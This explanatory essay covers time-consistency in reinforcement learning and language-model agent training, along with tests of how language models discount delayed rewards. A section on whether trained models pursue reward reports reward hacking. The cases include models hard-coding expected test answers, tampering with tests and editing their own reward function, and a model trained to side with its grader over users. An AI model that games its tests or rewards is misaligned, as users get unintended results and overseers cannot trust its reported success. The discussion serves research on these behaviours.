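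The designers get A if they optimise from x, but B if they optimise again one step later. The delivery robot had the same inconsistency because it forgot the label. This machine can tell x from y, but its network cannot express a rule that treats them differently, so the hybrid plan in the proof by replacement is again unavailable.

The designers could give each state a weight and maximise the weighted average of the values. They would then choose A only if x got more than about 77 per cent of the weight. Naik and colleagues see no reason to favour the starting state, since a long-lived agent may never return to it. They recommend maximising the average reward per step, which is higher under B here. That average is the same from x as from y, so the machine has no reason to change its policy when it reaches y. However, B's discounted value from the starting state is 1.5 lower than A's.

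Raising the discount factor γ above 12/13, or about 0.92, would also remove the conflict, because B would then be best from x as well. But the threshold differs from task to task. Naik and colleagues warn that designers don't know it in advance and that most algorithms for learning discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1.

Episodic tasks avoid the problem of definition, because the total reward of an episode ranks every policy, but the best policy the network can represent can still be time-inconsistent. If the machine ran for ten steps without discounting, A would still be worth 10 from x and B 8.5, while B would still be better from y.

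### Delusional bias

The machine's conflict arises even if the designers know the value of every policy exactly. Q-learning can add a different error when the agent bases a value estimate on a combination of later actions that no single policy its network can represent would produce. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier) calls this error *delusional bias*.

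The example has four states in a row and no discounting. The agent starts in state 1, and in each state it can continue to the next or leave. Continuing from state 4 earns 2 and ends the episode. Leaving state 1 earns 0.3 and has a 10 per cent chance of taking the agent to state 4; otherwise the episode ends. Leaving any other state earns nothing and ends the episode. The agent estimates all the values with just two weights, u and v.

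| State | Estimate for leaving | Estimate for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | 0.8u |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8u |
| 3 | 0 | −u |
| 4 | v | −u |

Continuing in every state would earn 2, but the agent continues from state 2 only if u is positive, and from state 3 only if u is negative. The best policy it can represent is to leave state 1 and continue from state 4 if it gets there, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The weights u = −2 and v = 0.5 produce this policy.

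Q-learning cannot stay at these weights. With u = −2, the estimate for continuing from state 3 is 2. Q-learning uses the best next action in its target, so the target for continuing from state 2 is also 2, while the current estimate there is −1.6. The update raises u to close this gap, but raising u also lowers the estimate for state 3, which set the target, and the estimate for state 4.

In Lu and colleagues' version, where the agent acts at random half the time during training, the weights settle near u = −0.235 and v = 0.279. In state 4, the estimated value is now 0.235 for continuing and 0.279 for leaving, so the agent leaves and gives up the reward of 2. Its policy is worth 0.3. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) retells the example and emphasises that the network could have represented the policy worth 0.5 but Q-learning failed to find it.

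The target for state 2 is correct only if the agent continues from state 3, but any weights that make the agent continue from state 2 also make it leave state 3. If training works through the states in reverse order, from 4 to 1, the agent comes to assign a value of 2 to continuing from state 1. No policy it can represent gets any reward by continuing from state 1, because reaching state 4 step by step requires continuing from both 2 and 3. An agent that acted on this estimate would be a naive planner, expecting a return of 2 and getting nothing.

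A larger network can make more choices together, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely. Lu and colleagues show that for any network of fixed size there is some set of choices it cannot make together, though a real task may not require such a set.

Their solution is to store the choices each value estimate assumes and discard estimates whose assumptions conflict. They tested it in small grid worlds, using deliberately limited estimators that could still represent near-optimal policies. The standard methods ended with zero-value policies in 9 of 10 trials on a four-by-four grid and in all 10 on a five-by-five grid, while the new method came close to the best possible value. The new method is impractical for large problems because checking for conflicts in a neural network is NP-hard.

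Su and colleagues instead add a penalty when the network's choices contradict those assumed in earlier updates. The penalty raised the scores of a standard neural-network version of Q-learning in 15 of 19 Atari games, and nearly doubled its score in Zaxxon. They report results for the best penalty in each game, which favours the method. Such a penalty can also help by making training steadier, so the scores are only indirect evidence that delusional bias is common in practice.

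### Evaluating one policy and choosing another

Many algorithms approximate policy iteration. They estimate the value of the current policy, then switch to the *greedy* policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, show that this process can converge to the worst policy available when the values are approximate.

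In each of their three examples, an agent goes left or right and then passes through two more states. Going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 2, and the examples differ only in when the rewards arrive. The network has to give the first state on each path the same value as the second state on the other path. It fits the values of the states on the agent's current path perfectly, which also determines its estimates for the other path.

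| Example | Estimates while going left (left, right) | Estimates while going right (left, right) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | 0, 1 | 3, 2 | Switches path every round |
| Two stable policies | 0, −1 | −1, 2 | Keeps whichever path it is on |
| Worst case | 0, −1 | 3, 2 | Always ends up going left |

In the worst case, left looks better whichever path the agent is taking. While it goes left, going right appears to be worth −1, because the second state on the left path is worth −1. While it goes right, going left appears to be worth 3, because the second state on the right path is worth 3.

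The agent in the worst case is badly suboptimal, but it never switches policies. The oscillating agent abandons its policy every round because of its estimate for a path it isn't on. If it learns only between episodes, it still follows a single policy within each one. If it kept learning during one long task that offered this choice repeatedly, it would switch policies partway through.

Young and Sutton tested Q-learning and two *actor–critic* algorithms, which train a policy (the actor) using separate value estimates (the critic). In the worst case, all three settled on the left path. In the first example, Q-learning oscillated, while the actor–critic algorithms settled on a random mixture of left and right.

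Young and Sutton then tried Q-learning with small neural networks. With four hidden units, the agent eventually performed well in all three examples. With two, it oscillated in the first example, and in the worst case most of the 30 runs came to favour the left path. Extra capacity therefore helps, and agents have plenty of it on common benchmarks. Young and Sutton note that an Atari game typically takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while the networks that play it can take up more than 4,000. They expect agents in more complicated worlds to lack this advantage.

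### The missing discount weight

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that raises its value fastest. In theory, the adjustment from step t should be weighted by γᵗ, as in the performance difference lemma. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* that practitioners usually omit this weight but still use discounted values. Standard versions of PPO, one of the most popular policy-gradient algorithms, do this. With γ = 0.99, step 100 should have a weight of about 0.37 and step 500 a weight of less than 0.01, but both get a weight of 1.

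When a policy is stored in a table, leaving out the discount weight doesn't stop the policy's value from converging to the optimum if every state can be a starting state and the updates contain no sampling noise. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*. A single policy is best from every state, so improving the policy for one state doesn't require making it worse for another. The states' weights therefore affect only the speed of learning, which can rise or fall when the discount weight is left out.

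In a limited network, the discount weights can change which policy training favours. When the machine with states x and y switches from A to B, it loses 6 in x and gains 0.5 at each step in y. With γ = 0.9, the later gains add up to 4.5, so A is better from the start. Without the discount weights, the later gains in a 100-step run add up to 49.5, and training favours B. B is not the best policy from x, but the machine would still choose it at y. Zhang and colleagues note that it is an open problem what updates without the discount weights optimise in general.

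The bias disappears as γ approaches 1. Wang and colleagues measure it by comparing how often the agent visits each state with and without discounting, and adding up the absolute differences. This total can never exceed 2. For tasks with episodes, they prove that it is at most

2L(1 − γ),

where L is an upper limit on the expected length of an episode. If L is 50, the bound is 1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.1 at γ = 0.999. If L is 1,000, the bound at γ = 0.99 is 20, which says nothing. A discount factor that looks close to 1 may therefore not be close enough for a long task. The error in the direction of the update also shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ.

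Wang and colleagues also trained small neural networks on three simple control tasks, both with the missing weight restored and without it. The two versions generally behaved more alike as γ rose. At lower values of γ, the version without the weight sometimes learned faster.

Setting γ to 1 everywhere would remove the mismatch, but it makes learning harder. When Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on simulated robots, a critic with no discounting usually did worse than one with a discount factor below 1, even though they scored the robots on undiscounted reward. In tasks they designed so that the reward changes sign after a certain step, the version with the correct discount weights did better, because early and late steps require different behaviour.

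### Training without a value function

An algorithm can also compare the scores of complete attempts instead of learning a value function, as in the language-model training outlined at the beginning. Young and Sutton point out that this method, *Monte Carlo policy gradient*, avoids both the oscillation and the convergence to the worst policy. Its updates follow the slope of a single objective, the expected return, so on average they don't push the agent away from the best policy its network can represent.

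Delusional bias can arise only if a method estimates the best next action, which this policy-gradient method does not do. It credits each attempt only with the reward earned in that attempt. Su and colleagues therefore say that the bias may not arise in policy-gradient methods. The discount mismatch also disappears if the rewards are undiscounted. However, the method is noisy because results vary widely between complete attempts, and this is the main reason researchers use value functions.

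Comparing complete attempts doesn't solve the problem of rarely visited states. The agent that stops for 113 can still get stuck with that choice, because it seldom or never sees what waiting at s₁ would earn. A limited network still has to compromise between states, as the machine does between x and y.

Starting some attempts from later states helps with the first of these problems. If some of the stopping agent's attempts began at s₁, it would learn to wait there. Moving on would then be worth more than stopping, and the agent could find a plan that is both optimal and time-consistent. But if more than about 23 per cent of the machine's attempts began in y, training would favour B, which the machine would still choose at y but which is worth 1.5 less from x.

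## Does large-scale training of language-model agents meet the conditions?

Developers usually train language-model agents by comparing the scores of complete attempts. An agent would be time-consistent if it maximised the usual score exactly and could see its whole transcript. Some variations on that score would make the agent inconsistent, and real training never reaches the exact maximum.

### The usual objective

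Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write out the usual objective. An episode starts with a task. The model then writes a series of tokens, such as a search query or a command, the environment returns the result, and the two continue in turns. When the episode ends, the agent receives a single *outcome reward* R(τ), where τ is the full record of the episode. No earlier token earns anything. Training aims to maximise the expected reward:

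J = E[R(τ)]

Nearly all training frameworks for language models sum rewards without discounting (γ = 1), according to a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. A correct answer therefore counts the same after 20,000 tokens as after 200. With γ = 0.999 per token, the agent at the start would value the short answer at about 82 per cent of its reward and the long one at almost nothing. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, argue that language-model training effectively requires γ = 1, because a response often becomes right or wrong only when it is complete.

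The proof by replacement applies directly, with the history so far as the state. The outcome reward is equivalent to having a fixed end date and no discounting, since everything up to the end of the episode counts in full and nothing after it counts. The agent may choose when to finish, but the end does not move later as the turns pass.

Ren and colleagues also prove that, with γ = 1, the return is the same whether each token or each turn counts as one action. With a smaller γ, designers would have to choose between discounting per token, which penalises long turns, and discounting per turn, which penalises taking many turns.

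### Discounting each turn

A constant discount factor below 1 can make an agent finish sooner, but it doesn't make the agent depart from its earlier plan. Suppose a coding agent has a draft program at turn 21. If it submits the draft, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Six more turns of checking would raise this to 90 per cent. With γ = 1, it checks. With γ = 0.95 per turn, checking is worth 0.95⁶ × 0.9 ≈ 0.66, which is less than the 0.8 from submitting now, so it submits. It would have planned to do the same at turn 1, because the 20 turns of delay multiply both values by the same factor.

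Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect on speed in *GEM* by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to play a game in which it guesses a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the environment told the model whether the number was larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which always guesses the middle of the remaining range and takes at most six guesses. Smaller values of γ led to shorter games, approaching the optimum, which Liu and colleagues put at log₂ 50, or about 5.6 turns.

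Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of attempts at the same task and credits each attempt by comparing its score with the group's average. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO usually treats a whole interaction as a single action, which fixes γ at 1. Developers who want efficient behaviour adjust the maximum number of turns instead of γ.

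In harder tasks, an agent may need the turns that discounting discourages. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to carry out requests in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. A request might be to move a wake-up alarm earlier and disable two other alarms. An automatic check would then cover each of the three changes. ProCredit reruns the checks after every turn during training and rewards any increase in the share that pass, in addition to the reward for completing the whole task. The paper compared two discount factors on 168 test tasks.

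| Model size (parameters) | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 | Tasks completed, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.48% | 71.53% |
| 9 billion | 68.20% | 78.15% |
| 35 billion | 65.13% | 78.65% |

Removing the discount added about 3, 10 and 13 points. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the discounted runs of the largest model varied widely (standard deviation about 7 points).

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to a "length tax". With γ = 0.95, each additional turn takes 5 per cent off the credit that earlier turns receive from later rewards. When every attempt at a task succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit more than 90 per cent of the time. On the hardest tasks, discounting cut the 9-billion-parameter model's average number of turns from 31 to 24 and its success rate from 19 to 10 per cent.

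The discounted version of ProCredit also has a less obvious problem, because it gives each turn the sum of two credits. One depends on the undiscounted score of the whole attempt, and the other discounts later rewards from the current turn. Ma and colleagues note that the two correspond to the same objective only when γ = 1. If we ignore the smaller rewards for progress and GRPO's scaling within a group, the weight on success n turns away is 1 + 0.95ⁿ. This depends on the delay but isn't exponential, so by Strotz's result it can cause reversals, as it does for the agent with the draft program.

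| How the agent weighs success | Submit or check, judged at turn 1 | Submit or check, judged at turn 21 |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0.80 or 0.90 | 0.80 or 0.90 |
| 0.95 per turn | 0.29 or 0.24 | 0.80 or 0.66 |
| Sum of the two | 1.09 or 1.14 | 1.60 or 1.56 |

With the combined weights, the best plan at turn 1 is to check the draft, but at turn 21 the agent does better by submitting it. Training adjusts the decision at turn 21 using the weights that apply at that turn, so it favours submitting. Ma and colleagues measured task success, not reversals, so we don't know whether this happened in their experiments. They recommend γ = 1, which removes the conflict.

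Other papers discount without mixing the two kinds of credit. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le et al., 2025) uses a constant discount per turn but allows at most three turns, so any penalty on length stays small. *Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu et al., 2026) uses a γ below 1 because it guarantees that the paper's estimates of each situation's value converge.

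### Scoring parts of a task separately

Developers can also give feedback on parts of a long task before it ends. This feedback causes reversals if an action gets more credit for the part it belongs to than for later parts.

Suppose developers divide a programming task into three segments and score each one. They credit each action with the full score of its own segment and half the score of later segments. In the second segment, the agent can make a quick patch, which adds 0.6 to that segment's score, or begin a rewrite, which adds 1 to the third segment's score. During the first segment, the patch counts as 0.3 and the rewrite as 0.5, so the best plan is the rewrite. During the second segment, the patch counts as 0.6 and the rewrite still counts as 0.5, so the agent makes the patch. The agent's discount weights are the same as those of the host who counts tonight's effort in full and all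 later effort at half.

If actions get no credit for later segments, the agent in the first segment has no preference between the patch and the rewrite. It also has no reason to leave code that makes the next segment easier.

Frequent feedback doesn't have to cause this problem. With γ = 1, ProCredit credits each turn with all the progress still to come, as well as the final outcome. For turn t, this is

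Gₜ = R + c(Φ_T − Φₜ₋₁),

where Φ is the share of checks that pass, T is the last turn and c is a constant. The only difference from the score of the whole attempt is the progress made before turn t, which the agent can no longer change, so both rank the remaining plans in the same order. If each turn got credit only for its own change in progress, the agent would avoid temporarily breaking one check even when it had to do so to finish the task. CompactionRL similarly avoids the problem by giving the same final reward to every stretch of work between summaries.

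A discount factor in a reward formula doesn't always discount delay. Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, reward an agent for exploring when new information would help it succeed. They multiply the value of that information by γ², because the agent needs one step to observe something and another to use it. This factor changes how much exploring is worth, but because it is the same whenever the agent explores, it doesn't by itself change how the agent weighs one date against another.

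### A penalty for drifting from a reference model

Developers sometimes penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. Let π(y) and π_ref(y) be the probabilities that the two models give to a complete response y. The objective is then to maximise the average of

R(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models, the same measure that RECAP uses to compare a summary with the original history.

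The best policy raises the probability of responses with high rewards:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing the objective in terms of π* gives β log Z minus β times the divergence between π and π*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the best policy.

Now suppose the model has already written an opening h. To find how π* continues, take the responses that begin with h and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1:

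π*(y | h) = π_ref(y | h) e^(R(y)/β) / Z(h)

This is the same formula that the model would get by solving the problem afresh from h. The plan is therefore time-consistent.

For example, suppose the reference model gives response X a probability of 1/2 and responses Y₁ and Y₂ a probability of 1/4 each. Both Y responses begin with the same word. Only Y₁ is correct, and β is such that e^(R/β) is 3 for a correct response and 1 for a wrong one. The optimal policy gives X, Y₁ and Y₂ probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Once the model has written the first word of a Y response, this policy continues with Y₁ three times out of four. Re-solving the problem from that word gives the same probabilities, because the reference model gives Y₁ and Y₂ equal probability and the reward triples the weight on Y₁. The policy still continues with Y₂ a quarter of the time from there, but no other mixture is better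 under the penalised objective.

When the agent uses tools, the formula for whole responses no longer applies exactly, because the agent cannot change the probabilities of what a tool returns. The conclusion still holds, because the logarithm for a whole response is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, which makes the penalty a sum of terms, one per token. The terms for tokens already written are the same for every continuation, so the proof by replacement applies as before.

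Some recent agent training leaves this penalty out altogether. Ma and colleagues omit it, and Ding and colleagues set its strength to zero.

### Comparing attempts within a group

GRPO calculates the credit for each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Yao and colleagues explain that the average is an estimate of the task's value under the current policy.

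Suppose rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the model succeeds on a task with probability w. The spread is then √(w(1 − w)). Let ∇w be the adjustment to the model that raises w fastest. In large groups, GRPO's average adjustment is

∇w / √(w(1 − w)).

Dividing by the spread doubles the adjustment for a task that the model solves half the time, and multiplies it by about 4.6 for a task that the model solves 5 per cent or 95 per cent of the time. An extra percentage point of success therefore counts about 2.3 times as much at a success rate of 5 or 95 per cent as it does at 50 per cent.

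As with pass@k, the multiplier is always positive, so the best policy for a single task is unchanged and still time-consistent. GRPO raises 2 arcsin √w, which increases with w. The multiplier matters when a network has to trade success on one task for success on another, because it changes which trades improve the objective.

This result also holds in small groups if rewards are only right or wrong, since a correct attempt in a mixed group always gets positive credit and a wrong one negative credit. It can fail with graded rewards. Suppose each group has two attempts, and the agent can choose either a certain reward of 0.3 or a 40 per cent chance of 1, which has the higher average. After division by the spread, the better attempt gets a credit of 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. The certain reward is higher than the gamble's 60 per cent of the time, so training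 favours it. An attempt's credit depends on another attempt, as it does under max@k, and the guarantee no longer applies. Larger groups reduce this effect. Ma and colleagues use eight attempts per task.

Some methods also compare attempts at the same turn. Yao and colleagues object that the attempts have usually reached different situations by then, so their average is a biased estimate of any one situation's value. Ma and colleagues nevertheless subtract a single average from all the turns in a group. They reason that the other attempts don't depend on what the agent does in this one, so subtracting their average doesn't change the expected direction of training. Including the attempt's own turns adds only a small correction. A poor estimate of a situation's value therefore makes training noisier without necessarily changing which behaviour it reinforces.

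### Limits on length

Agents cannot run forever, so developers limit how much they write. Yang and colleagues describe four ways to control length during training.

| Method | How it controls length |
|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | Gives zero reward to responses over a token limit, and lowers the limit in later rounds of training |
| LCPO | Penalises responses that depart from a length stated in the prompt |
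| LEASH | Raises the penalty while responses exceed a target length and lowers it while they are shorter |
| DAPO | Deducts more reward the further a response runs past a threshold |

All four rules can be part of the outcome reward, because they depend only on the finished response and the task. Even if a penalty rises steeply with length, the agent still maximises the expected value of a single number at the end. ThinkPrune and LEASH change their rules during training but keep them fixed within each episode.

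LEASH resembles Haviv's limit on time in bad states because it aims at a target length. But it enforces the target through a penalty, and the agent doesn't reapply the target halfway through a response. If the penalty for an extra token stays the same throughout the response, the plan that was best at the start remains best.

The agent also needs access to its remaining budget, which Ren and colleagues include in the history along with the number of turns so far. If the limit is hidden, an optimal policy is still consistent, as it is when the agent can't see the tiger, but the agent has to account for the chance of being cut off. Dropping the oldest tokens to fit a context window can do more harm, and so can a poor summary.

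Published limits vary widely. Ma and colleagues allow up to 50 turns of up to 2,048 tokens each in AppWorld. Ding and colleagues allow three turns of up to 8,192 tokens. Neither setup gives the agent experience of what to do after turn 50.

### What training corrects

If an agent reduces its chance of success by changing its plan, attempts with that change score lower on average, and training makes the change less common. The correction can be slow, because GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. Suppose attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time when the agent keeps to its plan and 50 per cent of the time when it switches halfway. Training still reinforces the switch in the half of those attempts that succeed. The expected gap of ten points reaches twice its standard error only after about 200 attempts of each kind.

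Setting γ = 1 helped Ma and colleagues' agents solve hard tasks, but it also removes the penalty for switching between equally good plans, unless the agent is close to its limit or the reward includes a penalty for length. An agent can abandon an approach, spend ten turns on another, return to the first and still earn the full reward, provided it finishes in time. With γ = 0.95, the ten wasted turns would reduce the value of later success by 40 per cent.

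An agent trained on outcomes also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because all the attempts get the same reward and none gets credit or blame. In ProCredit's training of its two smaller models, 55 and 39 per cent of these groups contained attempts that had made different amounts of progress. An outcome reward alone would not reflect those differences, including any that arose because the agent dropped a promising plan.

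Like other agents that learn from their own attempts, language-model agents get little correction for changes of plan in rare situations, and none in situations that no attempt reaches. The objective also excludes anything after the episode. Suppose an agent leaves a half-finished program for a later session. If developers score the two sessions separately, the agent earns nothing in the first session for work it does in the second. It may then leave poor notes in the first session, or ignore good ones in the second, without losing any reward for abandoning the overall plan.

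Individual updates aren't certain to improve the policy either. A classical guarantee of improvement requires each update to change the policy by no more than a set limit, and Li and colleagues prove that this limit shrinks to zero when γ = 1. Ren and colleagues derive a guarantee that holds for a fixed number of turns without discounting. However, it subtracts an allowance for error that grows roughly with the square of that number, so it is less useful for long tasks.

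### Do trained models maximise reward?

The proof shows that an exactly optimal policy is time-consistent when judged by reward. A trained model is not exactly optimal, so reward may not accurately describe what it pursues.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that mainly pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In his example, a human presses a button to reward an agent for putting trash away. The reward strengthens whatever led the agent to do this, probably a set of habits for recognising and moving trash. If the agent later learns about the button, it has no particular reason to seize it. It may even avoid pressing the button, because rewarding itself for doing so would make it less interested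 in trash.

One objection is that training selects the models that earn the most reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures whose main goal is to achieve it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level of a game. The agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

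Turner adds that theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy assume far more exploration than is practical. An agent that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself. Training therefore fails the fourth condition, exact maximisation over all policies.

Turner's argument is about methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Reward is clearly the target for a program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the plan with the highest prediction, but this is less obvious for a language model whose training only makes successful behaviour more likely.

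In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward that is already present. He maintains his main claim, however, and argues that people almost always use "reward hacking" to mean finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged its model Claude towards editing its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

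A commenter on Turner's later essay takes a position in between, arguing that models such as OpenAI's o3 try to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended, which can include tampering with tests. In the commenter's view, these models may not care about the reward signal itself, but they could become unsafe for similar reasons if this tendency grows.

Højmark and colleagues' full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), provides more direct evidence. When a grader rewards exactly what developers intend, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves like one that pursues the task. To distinguish the two, the researchers trained models on artificial documents that made them believe the grader's preferences conflicted with those of the user or developer, then recorded whose preferences the models followed.

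The tendency to side with the grader rose during reinforcement learning. The researchers also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to exploit its reward. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the unmodified model. These results are strong evidence that beliefs about reward can guide a model's choices. They don't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so they don't settle Turner's narrower claim.

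The answer affects how far ahead a model plans. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode, and argues that other, similar motivations are at least as plausible. A pure reward-seeker could keep to a plan until the episode ends but would have no reason to continue it in the next one, whereas an agent that cared about finishing a user's project would have one. If developers score each episode separately, the two agents could earn the same reward in training. Current models may fit neither description well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that they often take unintended actions to score well, but calls this behaviour "still somewhat incoherent".

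## Do trained language models choose consistently over time when tested?

If current models pursue reward only incoherently, as Redwood Research suggests, we can't tell from theory alone whether they keep to their plans. Several studies have offered language models the choices economists offer people. Most measure how patient a model's answers are, which doesn't show whether the model would later reverse its choice.

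### Adding the same delay to both rewards

The standard test is a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, repeated with the same delay added to both. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked models to choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. A model that takes the $100 both times is impatient but consistent, while one that switches from the $100 in the first choice to the $110 in the second may be inconsistent.

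An exponential discounter must make the same choice whether the earlier reward comes today or in a month, but a hyperbolic one need not. If the hyperbolic discount rate k is above 0.1 per day, the extra day's wait cuts the later reward's weight by more than 1/11 when the earlier reward comes today, but by less than 1/31 when it comes in a month.

Bini and colleagues ran the test 100 times on each of four large models.

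| Model | Consistent answers | Switched, as people often do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 93% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the 100 runs repeat one pair of questions in one wording. Both questions were in the same prompt, with an instruction to treat them separately, so a model could give matching answers just because the prompt contained both. The question also comes from a well-known 2002 review of research on discounting, so a model that switches may be repeating the human answer from its training data. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback also makes larger models answer questions about preferences more like people do. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses the same kind of test but asks for answers on a seven-point scale, which can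 also register a weaker preference.

A switch can also come from doubt about whether the later payment will arrive, as with the stranger who promises $1.1 million tomorrow. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) proposes a way to tell the two explanations apart. Someone who expects to give in to temptation should want to commit in advance, while someone unsure about the future should want to keep their options open.

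Even without such doubts, a switch doesn't prove that the model would abandon its plan. The model answers both questions on the same day, so the test measures what Halevy calls stationarity. By Halevy's theorem, a failure of stationarity implies time inconsistency only if the model's preferences depend on delay and not on the calendar date. For example, a model might be choosing for someone whose rent is due today. It takes the $100 today, but plans to wait for the $110 when it faces the same choice in a month, because no rent will be due then. If it does wait then, it has been consistent. Conversely, a model that gives matching answers today could still answer differently in a month.

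### How patient are the models?

Other studies always offer the sooner reward immediately and vary the later one. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), models chose between $1,000 now and various sums after 1 to 60 months. The delayed sum that a model treats as equal to $1,000 now shows how heavily it discounts that delay. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, and better than an exponential one. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size and the exponential fit got worse.

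This evidence shows only the shape of the discount curve on one date. It predicts reversals only if the model restarts the same curve each day. The consistent agents in Moghimi and colleagues' work do not restart it.

A test can miss an inconsistency if its sums and delays don't suit the steepness of the model's discount curve. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices and found values of k below 0.005, against about 0.013 for people. A model with k = 0.004 per day that restarts its curve would value $110 tomorrow at $109.60, so it would wait in both of Bini and colleagues' questions and pass their test. But it would be inconsistent over longer delays, because it would choose $50 now over $100 in a year, which it values at about $41, yet choose $100 in two years over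 $50 in one.

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to choose "for a user" between $100 right now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ran from $101 to $120 in one-dollar steps. They repeated every question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half of the repetitions. For each model, they found the annual interest rate that best matched its choices. The rates ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 of the 16 were at or below 7.5 per cent.

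To check that the models could do the arithmetic, Fish and colleagues also ran a version that stated the user's interest rate. The 15 models they tested this way chose correctly at least 94 per cent of the time. A separate reliability score measures how closely a model's choices match those of someone with one fixed rate, as exponential discounting would produce, with 1 as a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.98 for GPT-5, and newer models tended to score higher. But the $100 is always available immediately, so the test never repeats a choice with both rewards delayed.

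The studies' estimates are hard to reconcile. At the rates in EconEvals, $100 in a year is worth between $89 and $96 today. The values of k that Rios-Sialer and colleagues report would make it worth only about $39 to $63, even though their models were more patient than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024), which sampled each of 217 choices 100 times, instead found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people did. The models and questions differed, so these results don't show a trend.

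Part of the explanation may be that the models are answering different questions. A model that chooses for a user may be giving ordinary financial advice, and the rates in EconEvals are close to what savings or investments might earn. Such an answer is weak evidence of how the model would weigh its own success at a later step of a task, because the model doesn't receive the $100 and its training usually rewards finishing a task, with γ equal to 1.

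### How stable are the answers?

A discount rate is meaningful only if a model takes the dates into account. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this with 960 prompts offering $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and raising the larger sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. Of 30 models, only some of the most capable ones, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.

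In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B needed less extra money to accept a longer delay than a shorter one, the reverse of discounting. The larger Qwen3-8B needed more, as expected. They fitted these choices using only the gap between the two dates and the extra money on offer. Their formula leaves out how far away the earlier date is, so it cannot show the reversals that the common-delay test is meant to detect.

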